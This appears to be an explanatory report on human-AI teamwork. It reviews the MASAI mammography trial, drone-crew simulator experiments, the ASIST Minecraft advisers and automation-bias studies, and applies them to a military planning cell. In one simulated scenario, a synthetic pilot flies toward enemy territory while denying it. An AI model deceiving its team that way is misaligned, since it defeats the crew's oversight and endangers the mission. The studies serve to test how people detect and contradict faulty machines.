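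Gonzalez and colleagues collected no data of their own, and they say much of the existing evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and early prototypes. Some of their five design principles are better supported than others.

- Define goals and constraints. This rests on argument. If people must answer for a decision, they have to set the aims and limits, and the supporting references are largely about ethics and governance.
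- Build a knowledge infrastructure, with sources, records of decisions and a way to keep both up to date. Research on human teams shows that those with well-coordinated knowledge do better. The step from there to teams with AI is an inference.
- Organise attention and questioning. This has the most direct experimental support, since studies of people working with automated systems find that good alerts improve the detection of hazards and bad ones breed complacency.
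- Partition roles. Some studies find that teams do better with clearly defined responsibilities, but the main example, in which AI scores loan applications and officers decide the borderline ones, is an illustration. A 2024 meta-analysis on which the authors rely found mixed results for people and AI combined.
- Train and evaluate continuously. There is research on how people learn when to rely on a system, and a success with prototype planning software for space missions. That repeated cycles of review make a team steadily better is a reasonable expectation.

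Under the third principle, Gonzalez and colleagues write that clinicians trained to question AI outperform either clinicians or AI alone when the system supplies its evidence. But they cite a randomised experiment on a different question, how patients rate medical consultations.

*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, a position paper by Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) based on a workshop with 70 participants, warns, drawing on research on human groups, that different skills help a group only if it actively coordinates them, and that groups tend to discuss what everyone knows and neglect what only one member knows. For example, everyone in the cell reads the system's summary, but the intelligence officer may be the only one who knows that the source of a report has been wrong twice this month.

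### Two readers or one: the Swedish mammography trial

The best outcome data on dividing work between people and AI come from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system determined how many radiologists would read the images.

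In the procedure described by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2 per cent of the total. Radiologists saw the score before they began. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots but hid the marks, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their own reading. They could send a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues, and radiologists always decided whether to recall a woman for tests. The software failed to process 342 examinations, which two radiologists read as usual.

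The next table combines their results with the final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, which appeared in January 2026. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years.

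| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and the programme found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Some of the others may never have caused harm, but the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

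The interval cancer results support a more cautious claim than the university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases". The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The true rate with AI could therefore be anywhere from about a third lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the new procedure as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and they only just did. The trial therefore shows that halving the reading for most women did not greatly increase missed cancers, but not whether it reduced them.

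Several features of the division probably helped. A person still read every image and had a real decision to make. The software labelled 1.2 per cent of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them. Showing readers the score first was meant to make them slower to recall women at low risk and more alert with those at high risk. The danger is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who expects to find nothing. The totals are reassuring, but screening detected fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see, in the AI group (31 against 40), though this difference may be due to chance.

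The trial tested the score, the marks and the single reading together, so it cannot show which of them produced the result. Two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, added AI to a single human reading and found only 4 to 5 per cent more cancers. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to how the radiologists received the AI's information, but the software could equally explain it. The trial shows that AI improved on what these sixteen radiologists did without it, but it had no group in which AI read alone, so it did not test for synergy. All but two of the radiologists had more than five years' screening experience, and a clinic with newer staff might do worse.

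A software update can change the division of work without anyone deciding to change it. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions retrospectively using Norwegian screening data. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5 per cent. Under the Swedish rule, the newer version would send more of those cancers to two readers. This looks like an improvement, but a clinic would still have to check how many more healthy women's mammograms would also go to two readers.

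Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in this way, according to Lund University. A larger trial in Britain has started inviting women. It plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years to find out whether most images need only one specialist, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

A command post could borrow the idea of dividing work by case as well as by task. Interdependence analysis gives "select the intelligence" one rating, but a system may be reliable on satellite images of roads and poor on intercepted radio traffic. A cell could assign one reader to routine reports and two to doubtful ones. However, the scores used to sort the reports would be harder to check than those in cancer screening, where staff eventually learn which women had cancer and can compare the scores with thousands of known outcomes. A cell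 may never learn whether the bridge was clear on the nights when no convoy used it.

### Signs of a bad division

The first sign is that people have nothing left to do but watch. In what engineers call supervisory control, a person sets the goals, monitors the machine and steps in when something goes wrong. According to the National Academies committee, the term goes back to a 1934 study of human production teams, and supervisors have traditionally also assigned jobs and judged the quality of the work. If software takes over assigning and judging too, the supervisor only monitors, which decades of automation research show people do badly. One simple measure is how often anyone changes or rejects what the system produces. The Swedish radiologists declined to act on six in ten of their AI system's most urgent flags. If a planner has accepted every draft for a month, the drafts may be excellent,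 or the planner may have stopped reading them. Putting deliberate errors in a few drafts would show which.

A second sign is a handover that nobody is responsible for. The drafting system flags the bridge report as old, and the intelligence officer and the planner each assume the other will deal with it. In the Swedish trial, a rule set in advance sent any examination the software could not process to two radiologists. The cell needs a similar rule for each row of its table, stating who receives the flag, how to confirm it, and what to do if no answer comes in time, such as dropping the route. Without such a rule, the flag stays on a screen and nobody acts on it, as happened with the correct altitude on the Vincennes.

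The third sign is that checking takes longer than doing. Suppose the planner needs m minutes to draft a route by hand. The system drafts one in d minutes, the planner checks it in c minutes, and a share p of the drafts fail the check, so that the planner has to start again by hand. The average time with the system is d + c + pm, which is less than m only if

p < 1 − (d + c) / m.

With 40 minutes for the work by hand, one minute for the draft and 15 for the check, the system saves time as long as fewer than 60 per cent of its drafts fail. If a proper check takes 35 minutes, because the planner has to look up every report behind the route, the limit falls to 10 per cent. A slower process may still be worth having if it produces better plans, but a unit should measure the time it takes. The Swedish figures do not measure time, because they are counts of readings and meetings.

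A planner who is short of time will be tempted to skip part of the check on the system's route. If they do, the system will appear to save time, but its errors will go uncaught. It is better to make the check quicker, for example by linking each leg of the route to the reports it is based on. If the check can't be shortened without missing errors, the planner should draft the route by hand and have the system calculate the timings and fuel.

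## Arranging who tells whom what

In the convoy example, making the intelligence officer responsible for old reports helps only if the warning arrives while the drone still has enough fuel to check the bridge. The cell therefore has to plan its messages as well as its tasks.

Pushing is sending information before anyone asks for it, as when a nurse tells the doctor that a patient's blood pressure is falling. Pulling is asking for it, as when the doctor rings the ward for the latest reading. Pulling takes at least two messages, and somebody has to realise there is something to ask about. The planner never asks how old the bridge report is, because nothing about it looks old. Pushing avoids that problem, but every message interrupts someone, and false information spreads this way as easily as true information, as when a petty officer on the Vincennes wrongly called out that the airliner was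 descending.

### A drone crew in a simulator

Researchers at Arizona State University study message timing in a simulator modelled on the ground station of the US Air Force's Predator drone. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe the task. A navigator, a pilot and a photographer fly a drone to a series of targets, usually 11 or 12, and try to get a good photograph of each within 40 minutes. They communicate only by text chat. Each target needs three exchanges, in this order:

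1. Information. The navigator tells the pilot which point comes next, what kind of point it is, and what limits on speed and altitude apply there.
2. Negotiation. The pilot and the photographer agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera.
3. Feedback. The photographer tells the other two whether the photograph is good, so that the drone can move on.

A correct message can still come too late. If the photographer asks for more height once the drone is over the target, the crew has to wait while it climbs. To track this, the researchers calculate a coordination score for each target,

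κ = (t_F − t_I) / (t_F − t_N),

where t_I, t_N and t_F are the times of the information, the negotiation and the feedback. If the information comes 90 seconds before the feedback and the negotiation 30 seconds before it, κ is 3. A score below 1 means that the pilot and photographer negotiated before the navigator had sent the information.

A higher κ is not always better. Ten human crews using text chat had lower κ scores than ten using an intercom, but Cooke and colleagues conclude only that the two groups coordinated differently. Recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a text message. The voice crews performed slightly better on every mission, but the difference was not statistically significant. Crews with shorter delays tended to perform better.

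The experiments with a synthetic pilot measure success mainly by two scores, each out of 1,000. The mission score loses points for time spent with warnings or alarms on, for missed targets and, most heavily, for a low rate of good photographs. The target efficiency score loses one point for every second the drone spends within range of a target and 200 points for each bad or missed photograph.

### A human pilot described as a machine

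People might write differently to a machine simply because they think it is one. To test this, the researchers gave the pilot's job to a randomly chosen participant in each of 20 crews, out of sight of the navigator and photographer. They told those two that the pilot was a computer in ten crews and a person in the other ten.

Mission scores were almost identical with the supposed computer (256) and the acknowledged human (259), and the number of messages per mission was similar (109 and 102). In *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, Cooke and Myers (2013) had made the preliminary observation that crews ignored the supposed machine and wrote to it tersely. The final counts show no drop in messages, but they cover the whole crew's messages, not just those to the pilot. Crews with the supposed computer made more suggestions (696 against 511), though the difference could be due to chance.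 These crews also rated the pilot more highly and reported a lower workload by the last mission.

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), an overview of all three experiments, reports that crews that knew their pilot was human planned more and were more efficient at the targets than the other crews. It concludes that merely believing the pilot was a machine made it harder for the rest of the crew to plan and to anticipate what their teammates needed.

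There are two reasons to doubt this. The researchers asked afterwards whether participants had ever suspected that the pilot was human, and 90 per cent of the navigators and photographers in the "computer" crews said yes. The question was leading, so the true share is unknown. The accounts also disagree about the comparison group. Cooke and colleagues write that the crews in that group thought their pilot was at another location, as do Demir, McNeese and Cooke in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*. According to the overview, all three members signed consent forms together and saw each other. If they did meet, the meeting itself could explain why they planned more.

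### A cognitive model as pilot

In the next experiment, some crews had a pilot that really was software. *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates* (Myers, 2016) describes the program, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory built in ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory, attention and reaction times. The program read each chat message word by word, updated its record of the drone's situation, and chose its replies from templates. When a teammate asked a question, the program was obliged to respond. A timer kept it from repeatedly requesting or sending the same information.

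These rules let the program hold a conversation about flying the drone, but it had very little information about the other two jobs, so it did not reliably send the navigator and photographer what they needed when they needed it. They had to write to it in full sentences based on a template, because it had trouble with abbreviations and misspellings such as "haere" for "H-area".

The experiment compared ten crews that had this pilot with ten that had a novice human pilot and ten that had an experimenter as pilot. The experimenter knew the job well and followed a coordination script, asking the others for information at the right moments. The table shows averages, except in its last row.

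| Measure | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot with script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Target efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Pilot's individual score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 5.5, 5.8 | 14.2, 7.4 | 17.9, 12.7 |
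| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Determinism in one example crew | 52% | 34% | 47% |

The software crews' mission scores did not differ significantly from the novices', but their target efficiency was significantly worse. The mission score measures what a crew has achieved after 40 minutes, and gains in one area can offset losses in another. Myers's breakdown of the navigators' results suggests this happened. Navigators who worked with the software lost about 1 point for alarms, compared with 78 for those with a novice pilot. The navigators with the software tended to lose more for missed waypoints (904 against 682), though this difference just missed significance. Myers also thinks that the people may have changed how they worked to compensate for the software's weaknesses.

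Target efficiency leaves crews less room to compensate, because it counts every second near the target, and a late or repeated message there adds time. The 46-point gap equals 46 extra seconds per target if the photographs were equally good, or about nine minutes over a 12-target mission. If the crews were equally quick, it equals roughly one more bad or missed photograph for every four targets.

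In 120 test runs with simple programs as its teammates, the software averaged 889 points, which was better than the novice pilots did. With human teammates, it averaged 608. Part of the drop came from four missions in which the software stopped responding to its teammates. Even so, the drop shows that a test of taskwork can reveal little about a system that has to work with others.

The similar mission score also doesn't prove that the software was as good as a novice, because ten crews in each group are too few to show that. The expert's crews did far better than both the novice crews and the crews with the software. Their odds of dealing successfully with surprises, such as a new target, were also about four times those of the novice crews. An armed force that replaced an experienced pilot with this software would probably have seen its crews perform much worse.

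The software crews sent the fewest status updates and made the most repeated requests. They asked fewer questions than the other crews at the start, but their number of questions did not fall with practice as the other crews' did. In a good crew, people learn what their teammates need and send it without being asked, and the software crews seem not to have reached that stage. Cooke and colleagues conclude that these crews pulled more information than they pushed, but the counts in the table don't clearly support this, since the crews sent more than twice as many status updates as questions.

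Across all the crews, those that pushed more information tended to perform better. It is harder to say how much the expert's script helped, because the expert was also the best pilot and no group had an equally skilled pilot without the script. But asking the right question at the right moment is easy to program, so it is a promising behavior for designers to copy.

### How predictable the messages were

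The last row of the table gives determinism, which measures how often a crew's pattern of messages repeats itself. The researchers divide each mission into one-minute periods and note which of the three members sent a message in each. They then compare every minute with every other minute. Two minutes match if the same people wrote and the same people stayed silent. If the minutes that follow also match, the pairs form a run, which means that the crew has repeated a sequence. Determinism is the share of all matching pairs that belong to such runs:

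DET = (sum of l × P(l) for runs of at least l_min) / (sum of l × P(l) for all runs),

where l is the length of a run, P(l) is how common runs of that length are, and l_min is the shortest run that counts. For example, if 200 pairs of minutes match and 92 of them are in runs, determinism is 46 per cent. At 0 per cent the crew never repeats a sequence, and at 100 per cent it repeats itself perfectly.

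In the experiment with the disguised human pilot, one crew that thought its pilot was a computer scored 77.6 per cent for determinism, and one that knew its pilot was human scored 46 per cent. These two crews were chosen as illustrations. When Cooke and colleagues compared all 20 crews using the order of senders and receivers, they found no significant difference in determinism, although later analyses found more stable coordination in the crews that thought their pilot was a computer.

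The second experiment provides stronger evidence. *Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* classes the software crews as rigid, the novice crews as unstable and the expert's crews as metastable, meaning they had a routine but could leave it. The expert's crews performed best. A rigid crew might repeat the same exchanges even after a target has moved, and an unstable crew has no routine to rely on when it is busy.

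A unit should be careful about using determinism as a target. The measure doesn't account for the content of messages, and it counts silence as a pattern. In the example crew with the software pilot, high determinism tended to reflect periods when all three members sent nothing. A planning cell with the same score might have a well-practised routine, or its members might have stopped talking to each other.

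### When the pilot failed

The third experiment tested how crews cope when equipment or a teammate goes wrong. In each of 20 crews, an experimenter played the synthetic pilot, imitating the earlier software and its restricted vocabulary. The crews flew ten missions in two sessions, a week or two apart. McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, who give the number of crews as 22, describe three kinds of trouble:

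- Automation failures. The display that the pilot and photographer share went wrong, for example by giving a false distance to the target. The crew had 400 seconds to get a good photograph anyway.
- Autonomy failures. The pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed. The others had to keep sending it the correct information.
- A cyber-attack. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, the pilot flew towards enemy territory while denying that it was going there. To overcome the attack, the navigator or photographer had to notice and report it to an intelligence contact by chat.

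Scores and teamwork ratings improved over the ten missions, and crews pushed more information and pulled less as they gained experience. Over time they also overcame more of the display failures, but fewer of the pilot's own failures. They handled the cyber-attack poorly, even though the researchers had shown the navigators the forbidden waypoint during training and told them to raise the alarm if the drone headed for it. Practice at normal messaging therefore does not seem to prepare people for a teammate that sends false information. A message plan is also not enough in this case, because someone has to contradict the machine.

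*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* compares two crews in the final mission. In the successful crew, everyone sent more messages during each failure, and the crew overcame every failure, including the attack. In the other, the navigator sent nothing while the pilot was failing, and the photographer either did not notice the attack or did not anticipate what the others needed. Determinism was 48 per cent in the successful crew and 54 per cent in the other. The overview calls the successful crew more rigid, which contradicts its own definition of the measure, but a six-point gap between two crews is weak evidence either way.

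In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues analysed two experiments in which failures were deliberately introduced, tracking changes in the messages, the controls and the drone itself second by second. Crews that reorganised faster after a failure tended to handle targets more efficiently, though the link with mission scores was less consistent. This suggests that a unit should look at how quickly its messages change when something breaks, as well as how regular they are on a normal night.

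Almost all the participants in these experiments were students with at most a few hours of training. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues used the same simulator to study whether better training helps.

### Language models in teams

The software pilot was an older kind of program than a large language model and took over a decade and millions of dollars to build. In the other two experiments, a person played the pilot. A current language model can interpret abbreviations and misspellings, so the templates would no longer be necessary. The findings about anticipation may still apply, because a model can interpret every message it receives and still fail to warn the photographer if its designers have not given it the photographer's needs and deadlines.

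Recent experiments are of limited use here because they test somewhat different arrangements. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), people worked in pairs with either another person or an AI agent. Those paired with an AI sent 56 per cent more messages, a larger share of which were about the task, and made fewer direct edits to the work. But a person with only one partner never has to decide whom to tell, which is the main difficulty in a command cell.

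*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) studied teams with several roles and found the opposite. Teams that perceived one teammate as an AI talked less often and more briefly than all-human teams. When the task became harder, the all-human teams talked slightly more, while the teams with a perceived AI talked less, perhaps because people concentrated on their own jobs. Talking less may have contributed to their lower performance, but the experiment did not isolate its effect. Both kinds of team talked more when the communication rules were more open, so a unit's procedures can influence how much its teams talk.

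A language model can also comment on a team's messages without doing any of the team's work. *Teaming in the AI Era* (2025) tested a system that calculates seven measures of a team's chat, such as how similar the members' writing styles are, and then sends private feedback to each member and public feedback to the team. Fifty-four people in teams of three did three ten-minute tasks on Slack, a workplace chat service. Task performance was almost the same in the two conditions, at 60.4 and 62 per cent.

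These results suggest that adding an AI can increase or decrease how much people talk. A cell should therefore record its own messages before and after it installs such a system. The results do not show whether a language model would have been a better drone pilot than the older software.

### Advising rescue teams in Minecraft

DARPA's *ASIST* (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams) programme aimed to build AI that can infer what people are trying to do and what they know, anticipate what they will need, and help accordingly. In the programme's third study, Arizona State University tested AI advisers on three-person teams that searched a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft.

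A medic diagnosed injuries, an engineer dealt with rubble and weakened structures, and a third member searched for victims and moved them quickly. The team had to take each victim to the evacuation point for their injury. Each team worked with one of six AI advisers designed by different research groups. The adviser could see everything the players did, but it had no advance information about where the victims were. It could send text messages to one, two or all three players. Each team did two missions, and the analyses of results use only the second.

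In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the messages by content and compared the mix of message types with the mission results. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Type of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | A victim near you is ready to move | 3.2% | +0.32 |
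| Mission status | Three minutes are left | 6.5% | +0.25 |
| Motivation | Great job, keep going | 30.2% | −0.24 |

Teams that received a larger share of motivational messages also rescued fewer critically injured victims. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports that the advisers sent 2,067 messages over 232 missions, or about nine per mission. In one mission, the adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times and praised the team for adapting its behaviour another 11 times. Those 49 messages alone were more than five times the average for a mission, and none contained anything the team could use.

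Bendell and colleagues also looked at each adviser separately. Higher scores were associated with information sharing for one adviser, mission status for another, and advice on using each role's special abilities for a third. Players could place markers to show teammates where victims were, and some messages reminded them to do so. Worryingly for designers, with one adviser, teams that received a larger share of these reminders placed fewer markers and removed fewer outdated ones. The reminders may have annoyed people, or the adviser may have sent more of them to teams that were already neglecting their markers.

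The same doubt applies to the motivational messages, since an adviser may have encouraged teams because they were struggling. The analyses also measure each type as a share of all messages, so a team with a larger share of praise necessarily had a smaller share of everything else. The harm could come from the praise, from the lack of useful messages, or from other weaknesses in the advisers that praised most. Bendell and colleagues describe their results as exploratory and accept a high risk of false positives. Judging from their figures, each adviser had only about 14 teams, and neither analysis compares advised teams with teams that had no adviser.

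The correlations are also modest, with the strongest in the table accounting for about a tenth of the variation in scores. They are enough to justify leaving praise out of a command system, since doing so has no drawback and frees people's attention, but they don't show that an AI adviser improves a team's results.

### A message plan for the planning cell

Suppose that at 03:00 the planner asks the drafting system for a route over the bridge. The report that the bridge is clear dates from 21:00, and the cell has agreed that any report more than two hours old needs checking. The drone has fuel until 03:40. It needs 10 minutes to reach the bridge, 5 to look and 15 to get to its landing site, and the staff need about 3 minutes to read a warning and give the order. The latest useful time for the warning is therefore

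03:40 − 30 minutes − 3 minutes = 03:07.

The same warning at 03:15 would still be accurate, but it would come too late for anyone to check the bridge. The plan below includes such deadlines in the messages.

| Trigger | What the AI sends | To whom | When | If nobody confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A route depends on an old report | The report's age, and the time by which the drone must turn (03:10) | Intelligence officer, with a copy to the planner | At once, before it shows the route | Sounds an alert at the planner's desk at 03:05, and drops the route at 03:10 |
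| The officer asks for a check | The place, what to look for, and the turning time | Operator | At once | The officer calls the operator by voice |
| The operator's fuel update is late | A request for the current figure | Operator | Once, after five minutes | Uses a cautious estimate and labels it as one |
| The operator reports on the bridge | What the drone saw, when, and which routes it affects | Intelligence officer and planner | At once | Keeps the route marked as unchecked |
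| An option becomes impossible while the commander is choosing | Which option, and why | Commander and planner | At once, leaving the other options unchanged | The planner tells the commander in person |
| The road ahead of the convoy is blocked | The location, and the last point where the convoy can turn off | Commander and planner | At once, then every minute until someone answers | The planner radios the convoy to halt |

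Every message goes to someone who can act on it, and only the most urgent one goes out repeatedly. The first row names the officer as the person who must respond to the warning, so responsibility is clear even though the planner gets a copy. In the third row, the system asks for missing information at a set time, an idea taken from the expert pilot's script. Messages about the bridge should also name their source, so the planner can tell a new sighting from an old report passed on again.

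The AI stays silent in four situations:

- Nothing has changed since its last message, and no deadline is close.
- The recipient already has the information.
- The message would only praise or encourage.
- The commander is choosing, and the change is too small to rule out an option. The system then shows it on the planner's screen and waits.

Silence can also mean that the system has crashed, as the software pilot did in four missions. The screen should always show when the system last received data and whether it is still running. This is better than regular messages that all is well, which people soon stop reading.

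The plan also needs rules for the people. The intelligence officer has to tell the planner when a source has proved unreliable, because that may not be in any database. If the system fails, everyone should report what they can see and what they need, since the crew that recovered best in the simulator was one whose three members all wrote more.

A cell can check the plan by replaying an earlier night with an old report hidden among the new ones. It can then use the log to check whether the warning reached the officer by 03:07 and how long the officer took to answer. Over several rehearsals, people should ask fewer questions as they learn what to send each other. If people keep requesting the same information, the cell should add it to the table. If they confirm warnings but don't act on them, the system is probably sending too many, and the cell should raise the age limit or cut the least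 useful row.

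## Making it normal to question the AI and each other

A message plan can make the drafting system warn the intelligence officer that a report is old, but it can't make the officer tell the commander that the route the commander just praised looks wrong. That requires speaking up, which means voicing a doubt or contradicting what the team is doing, to someone who can act on it.

### Why juniors stay silent

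Most people who stay silent also speak up at other times. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* surveyed Ibero-American healthcare students and asked those with clinical experience about the previous four weeks. Sixty-nine per cent had stopped a colleague from making a harmful error, yet about 40 per cent had kept quiet when they saw a patient at risk. The barrier they named most often was fear of a bad reaction from professionals or mentors, followed by doubt about how to raise a concern.

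Rank makes it harder to speak up. *What inhibits “speaking up” for patient safety among healthcare workers?*, a survey in Malaysia, found that junior and recently hired staff were less likely to speak up, as were those in emergency and intensive care, where a mistake can be fatal within minutes. Doctors often expect to be shamed if they object and the case turns out to be unclear. One student in *Raising professionalism concerns as a medical student* watched a consultant ignore a crying patient and said nothing, explaining, "I haven't earned that right yet". Another felt powerless against a head surgeon because it would be a student's word against that of someone far more experienced. Students in the Ibero-American survey also named doubts about their own competence as a barrier. These surveys and interviews show the reasons people give, which may not be the only ones.

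Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can ask a question, admit a mistake or disagree without being humiliated or punished. It doesn't require people to be gentle with each other. It depends heavily on how leaders respond when somebody objects. A worker quoted in *Organizational determinants of psychological safety and occupational stress in healthcare* pointed out a recurring error in supply handovers and reported being told to "just focus on my work". Such an answer also teaches others who hear it not to speak up.

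Someone must also act on the doubt. On the Vincennes, an officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody followed up.

### Automation bias, and what rank adds to it

Automation bias is following a machine's advice when other available information shows the advice is wrong. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, such as taking a route the system wrongly recommends, from errors of omission, such as missing a danger because the system gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

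The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

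Explaining an AI's output does little to protect people from its errors. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. People also defer more when advice is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

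Suppose the commander says, "The system recommends the bridge, and I agree." An intelligence officer who disagrees has to contradict both a superior and a machine that has apparently processed every report. The officer may also assume that the commander has checked the system's work, while the commander takes the officer's silence as agreement. The same problem can arise when a consultant reads out an AI diagnosis on a ward round.

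This combination is plausible, but the experiments below test its parts separately. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a simulation of an intensive care ward. Thirty-eight physicians each prescribed fluids and a blood pressure drug for six patients with sepsis, then saw an AI recommendation for each patient, which was dangerously wrong in two cases. In one of those two cases, a researcher playing the bedside nurse made up to three scripted attempts to persuade the physician to accept the recommendation. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and allowed the unsafe treatment. This is a small effect, but a nurse has less formal authority over a doctor than a consultant has.

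### The Zurich intensive care study

An AI system could also make it easier to speak up, because a junior can point to its data instead of relying on personal judgement. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness*, looked for this effect among 180 intensive care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital. The participants worked in 45 teams of four, and each team treated a mannequin in one of three emergencies: a heart attack with a disturbed heart rhythm, multiple injuries with a collapsed lung, or septic shock. The AI was a self-adjusting ventilator, which every participant had used for at least six months.

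Observers coded 9,850 events from video into five categories: asking a colleague for information, looking up information on the ventilator, using other equipment, proposing a new hypothesis about the diagnosis, and speaking up. They counted a doubt as speaking up only if it contradicted what someone was saying or doing. Two specialists scored each team's diagnosis and treatment against a checklist, and the researchers split the teams at the median score into 22 better and 23 weaker teams.

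The two groups spoke up about equally often (5.7 and 4.7 times per 20 minutes), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers then compared how often one behaviour directly followed another with how often it would if the order were random, and expressed the difference as a z-value. A z-value above 1.96 means the sequence is significantly more common than expected by chance, and one below −1.96 means it is significantly rarer.

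| First behaviour | Next behaviour | Better teams (z) | Weaker teams (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator | New hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the ventilator | Speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague | New hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague | Speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the better teams, people who had just consulted the ventilator were unusually likely to propose a new explanation or voice a doubt. People in both groups were less likely than chance to do either after asking a colleague, although the last figure in the table is not quite statistically significant.

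Bienefeld and colleagues give a p-value of 0.012 for the z of 1.55, but a z of 1.55 corresponds to about 0.12, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point. If the z is right, weaker teams showed no reliable link between the ventilator and new hypotheses. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other does not prove that the groups differ. A rough test of this divides the gap between the two z-values by √2. For speaking up, this gives (5.09 − 0.87) / √2 ≈ 3.0, a clear difference, but for new hypotheses it gives about 1.0, which is no evidence of a difference. Even this test tends to overstate the evidence for a difference, because it treats events within the same team as independent.

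The study was also observational. A good team may consult the ventilator because somebody already suspects a collapsed lung, in which case the doubt prompted the consultation rather than resulting from it. The median split puts two nearly identical teams in different groups if they fall on either side of the line. If one emergency was easier than the others, some teams may also have ended up in the better half by luck. The negative values for colleagues may partly reflect how conversation works, since a question usually leads to an answer or another question before anyone proposes a theory.

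The biggest limit in applying these findings to a command post is that the ventilator does not talk or recommend a diagnosis. People opened tabs on its screen and read measurements, which is closer to checking a gauge than to taking advice. A language model that confidently names a diagnosis might end the discussion instead of starting one. The researchers also warn that if people "hide behind the technology" to speak up, doubts that no machine supports may go unspoken. In a command post, these could include an officer's distrust of a source.

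### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of the physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

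| Measure | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% CI −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% CI −26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the raw gap of 11.6 points means a loss of about 23 points on each case with a planted error. The trial had no group without AI, so some of that loss may come from missing the help the other group received rather than from being misled. Even so, 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the AI did not neutralise its errors.

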